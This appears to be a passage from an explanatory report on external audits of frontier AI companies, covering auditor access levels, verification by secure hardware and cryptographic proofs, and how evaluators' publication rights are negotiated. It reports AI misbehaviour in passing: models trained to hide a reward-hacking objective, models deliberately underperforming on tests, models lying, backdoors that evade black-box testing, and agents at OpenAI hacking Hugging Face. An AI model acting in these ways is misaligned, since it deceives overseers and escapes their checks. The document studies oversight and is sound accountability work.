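By the time METR published its review of the research-automation claim in May 2026, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR said in a footnote that its review didn't apply to that model, but someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily have missed this. Anthropic issued another risk report in August. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

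## How much access does an auditor need?

To check the virology score properly, the auditor needed both the company's logs and the model with its safeguards off. A company can grant one of these kinds of access while refusing the other.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds, three with names borrowed from software testing. The table shows how each kind applies to the virology score.

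| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about the 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any question the auditor asks | Whether the model does better on new questions or with other prompts |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each word | How close the model came to answers it got wrong |
| White-box | All the internals: the weights, and the activations (values that the network computes as it works) | Signs that the model knew answers it didn't give |
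| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal results | The other four runs, and when the company chose 65% |

Interviews with staff also belong in the last row. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through the company's servers but can't copy its weights.

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models mostly had black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. No one can try every input a model could receive, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They also can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

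Another 2024 paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

Researchers don't use these labels consistently. Casper and colleagues say that fine-tuning (training the model further on the auditor's own examples) requires at least de facto white-box access, while later work counts it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do, not just give the label.

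### Information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time as three separate things. They combine these into three levels. (These are separate from the four AI Assurance Levels.)

- AL1: the model's outputs, including its written reasoning and versions without safeguards; basic information; at least 20 business days
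- AL2: also word probabilities, fine-tuning and the safety filters' responses; detailed descriptions of the company's own tests
- AL3: also all model internals; full internal reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum it allows. Evaluators have often had less time than AL1 provides. For example, two organizations had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, although they judged AL2 clearly within companies' reach. They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

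Word probabilities show how deeper access can save time. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the right option a probability of 55%. Someone who sees only the answers has to ask many times to discover that, while someone who sees the probabilities can ask once. In Miller's example from earlier, where question difficulty is spread evenly, seeing the probabilities would reduce the standard error as much as tripling the number of questions. (This doesn't work when the model reasons at length first, because each run of reasoning can lead to different probabilities.)

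Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly offset a short schedule, but they doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. An evaluator who can only query the model will struggle to find one, even with the full training data.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far one resource can replace another. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it had and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained. The number of parameters represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times, then looked for combinations that gave equally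 good audits.

| Audit question | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

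A classifier here is a model that makes a yes-or-no prediction. In each task, the probe's access began with the model's output, then expanded to include a raw score or word probabilities, and then the network's hidden layers (the stages between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

**Fairness gaps.** Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers to have a wide range of gaps between two groups, and measured the average error in the probe's estimates. Deeper access reduced the error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries by 4 to 10 points if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor sampled 50 people from each group and the predictions were split about evenly, subtracting one average from the other would give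 an estimate with a standard error of about 10 points. Seeing the hidden layers wouldn't remove that error, because it comes from which people happened to be sampled.

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one input but reports the model's response to another. To make the substitute plausible, Goyal and colleagues chose one that reversed the prediction but had similar confidence. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

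With only the prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing and the first one by 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. That is far from reliable detection, although the average includes probes with very little data. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little. The result also depends on how carefully the cheat chooses substitutes. When the researchers used a cruder method to choose them, the raw score alone was enough to catch nearly all of them.

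**Lies.** In the third task, the language models said whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer given under those instructions counted as a lie if the model otherwise answered the same question correctly. The table shows the largest probe's average AUROC across the four models.

| Labelled replies | Text only | Plus word probabilities | Plus one hidden layer | Plus five more layers |
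|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An auditor with word probabilities and 1,000 replies does about as well as one with only the text of 3,000 replies, so in this case the probabilities make up for having fewer replies. A missing hidden layer is harder to make up for. A probe with one layer and 100 replies beat one with no layers and 3,000 replies, and making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

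Results for individual models differed from the averages. With a smaller probe and 3,000 replies, text alone gave 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the only one for which 3,000 replies with word probabilities (0.88) beat 100 replies with one hidden layer (0.85). A rule that sets how much access auditors need based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

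These probes also failed to generalize. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made generalization worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognize an instruction to lie, which other lies may not involve. An auditor who chose deep access because of the 0.99 average could be badly misled.

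### What simulated audits leave out

Goyal and colleagues knew which answers were lies, but a real auditor rarely has 3,000 labelled examples to learn from. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features, so those results may not carry over to large models. A better audit method might achieve more with the same resources. Some of the reported gains, including those for fairness, come from the best of the 64 runs, so they overstate the typical gain.

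The finding that computing power matters little for catching lies applies only to the size of the probe. Someone testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities spends most of the computing power on running the model, with long reasoning and many attempts. The experiments didn't vary how much computing power was used to run the model. They also didn't test documents, logs or interviews, although the framework could include some of these.

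Still, the results help reconcile the two views about replacing one kind of access with another. More queries can replace deeper access only when the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. They can reveal a fairness gap, for example, but not a well-chosen substitute answer. A regulator would do better to set access requirements for each audit question than to demand one level for everything.

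### The 2025 auditing game

*AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

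This supports the case for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, and a company might be more willing to share one than the other.

*AuditBench* mentions another 2025 game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. This is a direct concern for the virology claim, because a low score benefits the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities, and that activations may help detect deliberate underperformance.

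### Proof from secure hardware

An auditor who works through the developer's servers has to trust that the answers come from the right model. Secure hardware can provide evidence of this without giving the auditor the weights. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works like this:

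1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a known software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running, and both sides check it before sending anything.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
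5. It publishes a signed record that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the exact model, code and questions.

Customers can later use the model inside another enclave, which checks the fingerprint and signs each reply. This gives them evidence that they are using the audited model and not a cheaper or less cautious version.

The prototype ran three benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It ran at 1.84 tokens (word pieces) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from using general-purpose processors, which also forced the team to compress the model. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version. A loss of that size would invalidate the virology result, because that score is only three points from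 the threshold.

Newer GPUs can run in a secure mode with much less overhead, though measurements vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 lost 4–8% of its speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5–20.2% when many requests arrived at once, using models of up to 30 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the newer B200 lost 1–3% with careful configuration but 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. Even the larger losses are acceptable for an audit.

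Everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on different makers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

The signed record also can't show whether the test was any good. It would certify a score even if the answer key were faulty. Because only the overall result leaves the enclave, nobody outside can re-mark the answers. An auditor could avoid this by writing the test code to also release the mark for each question.

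### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights or requiring trust in a chip. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes how a buyer could use such proofs to check a model's accuracy. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights so that it can't switch models later. The buyer then sends the test questions, and the developer returns the answers with proofs that the fingerprinted model computed them. The buyer checks the proofs and marks the answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) packages such proofs into a certificate that a private model reached a stated score on public questions.

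Computing time has been the main obstacle. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 986 seconds of preparation and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and calls such methods impractical for commercial use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, 341 times as long as running the model normally.

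*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reduced the overhead to between 41 and 50 times. One GPU proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. At that rate, proving 200 virology answers of that length would take about five hours and cost about $13. Checking them would take another hour on one ordinary processor core.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, which is only 100 runs of a 200-question test. He therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. The method also needs exact whole-number arithmetic, so the proofs cover a converted version of the model rather than the original. On one set of texts, the converted model's first choice of the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On two newer models, the conversion changed scores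 on a standard knowledge test by at most 1.6 points, which could still matter for a score near a threshold.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It has proved answers from a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at around 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows a passage. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser rule, but a reply that the company had cut short would still pass. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents a design for commercial services that needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400.7 billion parameters.

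Methods that need less computation give up some certainty or secrecy. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers. If a developer tampered with one of 80 layers and the auditor checked eight at random, the auditor would have a 10% chance of catching it. The paper's test on a 70-billion-parameter model was a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the preparation for a 7-billion-parameter model to milliseconds, but it relies on weaker assumptions and reveals some of the weights.

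If the virology developer had provided a full proof, nobody could doubt that its model wrote the 200 answers. If the auditor also chose the random seed that determines the model's word choices, the developer couldn't report the worst of five runs. But the proof would be just as valid if the model had held back, if the prompts were poor or if the questions had nothing to do with laboratory work. It also couldn't show when the company chose its 65% threshold. To find that out, an auditor would need access to documents and staff.

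### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason to limit an auditor's access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that white-box access might let someone reconstruct part of the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Training data and logs can contain personal information, so privacy is a reasonable objection to handing them over in full.

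Security is a more serious concern when evaluators test for dangerous abilities, because someone with access to a model without safeguards could misuse it. Companies also need staff to supervise this access, often just before a release.

These risks are real, but they don't all justify refusing access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary public access to copy models' abilities, extract training data and bypass safeguards, so some of the risk exists even without auditors. A company can also have auditors work on its premises or through its servers, give them temporary accounts and record everything they open. Charnock and colleagues believe such measures would probably be enough, mainly because other industries use them. They haven't tested this on a frontier model, where a single theft of the weights could be irreversible.

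The experiments also suggest that a company has a good case for refusing to reveal its model's internals for a fairness audit, since they hardly improve the estimate. In the lie-detection task, most of the benefit came from one hidden layer, so a company could give auditors access to that layer through its own servers and keep the rest private.

### How evaluators protect confidential material

Companies' willingness to share also depends on how well evaluators keep secrets. METR published a description of its precautions in February 2026. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". The researchers evaluating a model use its codename even in conversations where everyone knows which company made it. Only those researchers can see the model's answers.

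New METR employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries shown on meeting-room displays, or bets on public prediction markets about things they may have inside knowledge of. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can leak information. Staff can log in only with approved security devices, and software monitors for unusual activity. METR also logs slips and near-misses, and outside experts advise it on security.

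These precautions have drawbacks for everyone else. If only a few researchers can see a model's answers, fewer colleagues can catch mistakes in the analysis. METR also asks its staff to avoid sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as saying that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. Its researchers are among the few outsiders who might know whether such a remark is true.

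## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

An evaluator that agrees to keep a developer's secrets also has to agree with the developer on what counts as a secret. Suppose the auditor in the virology case has found that the model averages 67% with its safeguards off, and that the developer ran the original test five times. If the contract requires the developer's approval to publish the report, the public may never see either finding. Even without a veto, the developer may have the right to redact particular facts. It could delete the 67% and the number of runs but leave in the auditor's conclusion that the evidence doesn't support the developer's claim. Readers would then have to decide which side to trust without seeing those findings.

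In the United States, private contracts determine what an outside evaluator may publish, at least until Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. Several evaluators described their contracts publicly in 2026, so readers can compare them.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, resulted from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

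METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of the non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

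METR also made some large concessions, including letting any company leave the pilot without public notice until that company approved the release of its information. The four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. Suppose five companies join a future round, and each has an independent one in five chance of receiving a private report so bad that it prefers to leave. The chance that at least one leaves is then 67%, and if that happens, the public report will make the industry look safer than it is.

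The report opens with a statement from METR that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR decided what was important, and it acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without any mention in the report. A detail that doesn't affect the evaluator's conclusion may still matter to someone else. The virology auditor could honestly call the number of refusals unimportant, because the model scored above 65% in the reruns anyway, but a company building a laboratory tool would want to know how often the model refuses.

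METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the exercise and was one reason it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak, marginal claim is ordinary editing, but METR's reluctance to contest redactions is more worrying because readers can't judge what they haven't seen. One reader commented on the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

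### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to work at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the team's preliminary answers to seven agreed questions. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

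The team had planned a single two-day visit. Its first private report raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the team back to clarify them. The team pointed out in a second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit. Private drafts can improve an investigation because the company can fill gaps in the evidence before the public sees the result.

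OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed some figures from the public report, and part of a name that one agent had given itself. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public one, citing intellectual property. The team paraphrased some of the other passages and marked them as paraphrases. This makes it harder to judge an agent's intentions, because readers have to accept the investigators' interpretation, and the investigators weren't always sure what a passage meant.

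OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions. METR reports that it responded by making corrections and editing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Changing the emphasis can change what readers remember, even if every fact stays in. METR published both the original and revised versions of its sabotage review of Anthropic. Doing the same here, with the redactions applied to both versions, would let readers judge such edits.

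The team acknowledged other limits. It had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI used the team's findings in its own report on the incident, but the team didn't see that report before publication or check its claims. The team's involvement therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's account was independently verified.

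METR again disclosed that concern for its relationships with companies had affected its judgement calls, including in the redaction process. This time it also worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. That worry is reasonable, since METR can't investigate anything without an invitation, but it also gives evaluators a reason to go easy on the companies whose incidents are most serious.

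### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase makes clear who can remove facts from a report, so an evaluator could control the wording and still lack permission to include the evidence.

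The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on September 18 asks companies to let evaluators publish their findings and evidence, along with their methods, the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation. A company could request redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could also speak to the company's board without going through its managers, and would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits over unflattering conclusions.

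Several of the signatories run evaluation organizations, so they would benefit from these terms. The letter also doesn't name anyone to decide whether an interest is "critical". This matters because a company can describe almost any detail of how it trains a model as intellectual property.

OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles would give companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, and let companies request redactions. The delay has a good precedent in computer security, where researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. If an assessor finds a way around a model's safeguards, waiting for the repair protects people. That reason for waiting doesn't apply to an error in a published score, because attackers can't exploit the error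 and people may be relying on the score.

Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly offered outside evaluators less freedom in private negotiations than in their public promises. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that they wanted strict control until at least October 5. According to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

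These accounts come from unnamed people, but the companies' replies support part of them. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

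Newcomers may well misread unfamiliar evidence, as Anthropic seems to fear, but a right to comment on drafts would let the company point out such mistakes. A right of approval also lets it block correct findings, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

### Anthropic's terms in practice

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove certain categories of information. The headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, says that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal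 AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge how freely METR can publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

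METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the report's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It did so at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR also warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. An outside expert might have preferred a different interpretation but had no chance to propose one.

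The redactions didn't prevent criticism. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

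METR could also compare the public version of the August report with the private one. Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

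Readers of the public report could not have noticed the difference. Anthropic let METR reveal it, which is some evidence that the company wasn't using redactions simply to avoid embarrassment. But this disclosure doesn't show whether the evidence that stayed secret was more or less flattering.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the models' internal workings. The announcement includes protocols for settling disputes, using information from employees and delaying publication while OpenAI responds to problems.

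Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give Transluce editorial control but let OpenAI read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to tell which questions it investigated and which it had no means of investigating.

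Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. This restriction may matter more. If the virology model were still internal, the public would learn nothing about its 67%, however carefully the auditor disguised the company's secrets. Apollo Research has argued that some of the most severe risks may arise while a model is used only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can learn of problems that Transluce can't make public.

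Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms won't settle a dispute over a fact that is both unfavourable and confidential, as many important facts will be.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company ran the virology test five times. Apollo could look for the other four runs in the logs, if its access covers them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim formally. This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, but it also gives the company a say over evidence from its own staff. If OpenAI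 declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The work could be valuable without giving the public much of a check on OpenAI's claims.

| Engagement | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can disclose about the removals | Another limit on what readers learn |
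|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies, May | Any non-public information about itself | Whether anything important to its conclusions is missing | A company could leave without public notice |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether anything important is missing | At most 30 verbatim quotations of agents' reasoning |
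| METR at Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended heavily on them | Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable (on request) | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Information from employees needs confirmation |
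| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Intellectual property and other non-public information (on request) | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No results about internal-only models |

Every row includes the evaluators' right to disclose that something important is missing, but none of the descriptions mentions a right to publish evidence over the company's objection.

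### The companies' reasons and their critics

Anthropic withholds information from the public to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. Both companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

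The second measure seems a reasonable way to prevent leaks, though it would make it harder to compare companies. Observers are a worse idea, because employees may be reluctant to tell an evaluator about a problem while a colleague is listening. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

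Decisions about publication are hardest when a fact is both secret and important for safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. METR's November assessment is an example. The methods that let AI speed up Anthropic's research could help a competitor, but an outsider would also examine them to judge how dangerous the acceleration is. A company and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about publishing them.

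Companies also point out that the field is new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that no standards exist for how embedded evaluators should report their findings, and OpenAI made a similar point to NPR. But the AI Evaluator Forum already has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, for evaluators' operating conditions. METR used it for the pilot with four companies, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. The lack of settled standards can excuse some early mistakes, but it doesn't explain why the company should make the final decision about what evaluators may publish in the meantime.

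Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The article predates the October terms, but the objection still applies to them. Even a strong right to publish is worth little if the company can decline to renew the arrangement after the first critical report. METR's own disclosures suggest that the risk of losing the arrangement does put pressure on it.

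On the other hand, METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, despite depending on the company. In May, for example, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But outsiders can't tell how much more critical METR would have been if it had a legal right to return.

### Ways to settle disputes over redactions

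**A statement of what is missing.** The simplest remedy is to make redaction statements more informative. A statement that "some redactions were important" tells readers to be careful without telling them what to doubt. The virology auditor could write:

> The company removed three passages. One described our prompts for overcoming refusals, and our conclusion does not depend on it. The conclusion does depend on the other two, which concerned the model's score with safeguards off and the number of times the company ran its test, so the public evidence alone does not establish it.

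This statement reveals the kind of evidence without giving the prompts, the score or the number of runs. Its last sentence is the most useful because it separates what readers can check from what they have to take on trust. METR's table of withheld evidence comes close to this approach. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write, and the company can't plausibly object that it gives away a secret unless even the category of evidence is sensitive.

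Disclosing a redaction doesn't restore the evidence that was removed. A company that doesn't mind an unfavorable redaction statement can still remove whatever it likes, and readers may start to ignore these statements if every report carries one.

Without a deadline for its review, a company could prolong a disagreement until the report no longer matters. If the virology developer released its model in three weeks but took six to review the draft, customers would be using the model for three weeks before they saw the finding. A contract could give the company ten working days to propose redactions, with a reason for each, and let the evaluator publish anything the company hadn't objected to by then. Dangerous details, such as a method for bypassing safeguards, would need an exception so that a missed deadline didn't make them public.

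Redactions could have an expiry date too, since a training method that is commercially valuable today may be common knowledge in a year. When a redaction expired, the company would have to justify keeping the passage secret or let the evaluator restore it. The restored passage would come too late for a decision about the current model, but it would let outsiders check whether the evaluator had judged the evidence well.

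**A neutral arbiter.** Deadlines don't help when both sides have replied promptly and still disagree. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go directly to the committee. The committee is more independent than the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

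An outside arbiter could read the disputed passages in private, as a judge can with confidential documents, and rule on each one. The AI Evaluator Forum's list of protected interests would be a good starting point for the rules. The arbiter might let the virology auditor publish the 67% and the number of runs, which would hardly help a competitor, but not the prompts. The arbiter would need technical expertise and strong security, and every additional person who sees a secret could leak it. The rulings would also have to bind the company, which could otherwise ignore them.

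An evaluator could send its unredacted report directly to a regulator. This would address commercial secrecy particularly well, because a regulator doesn't build competing models. Anthropic's fear of accelerating other developers is a reason to keep evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government office with good security.

The law is inconsistent on this. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives external evaluators' reports where available. The Illinois audit law lets a developer redact even the copy it sends to the state. An evaluator bound by contract to stay silent might therefore be unable to warn Illinois officials about a passage the developer had removed, unless another law protected the disclosure.

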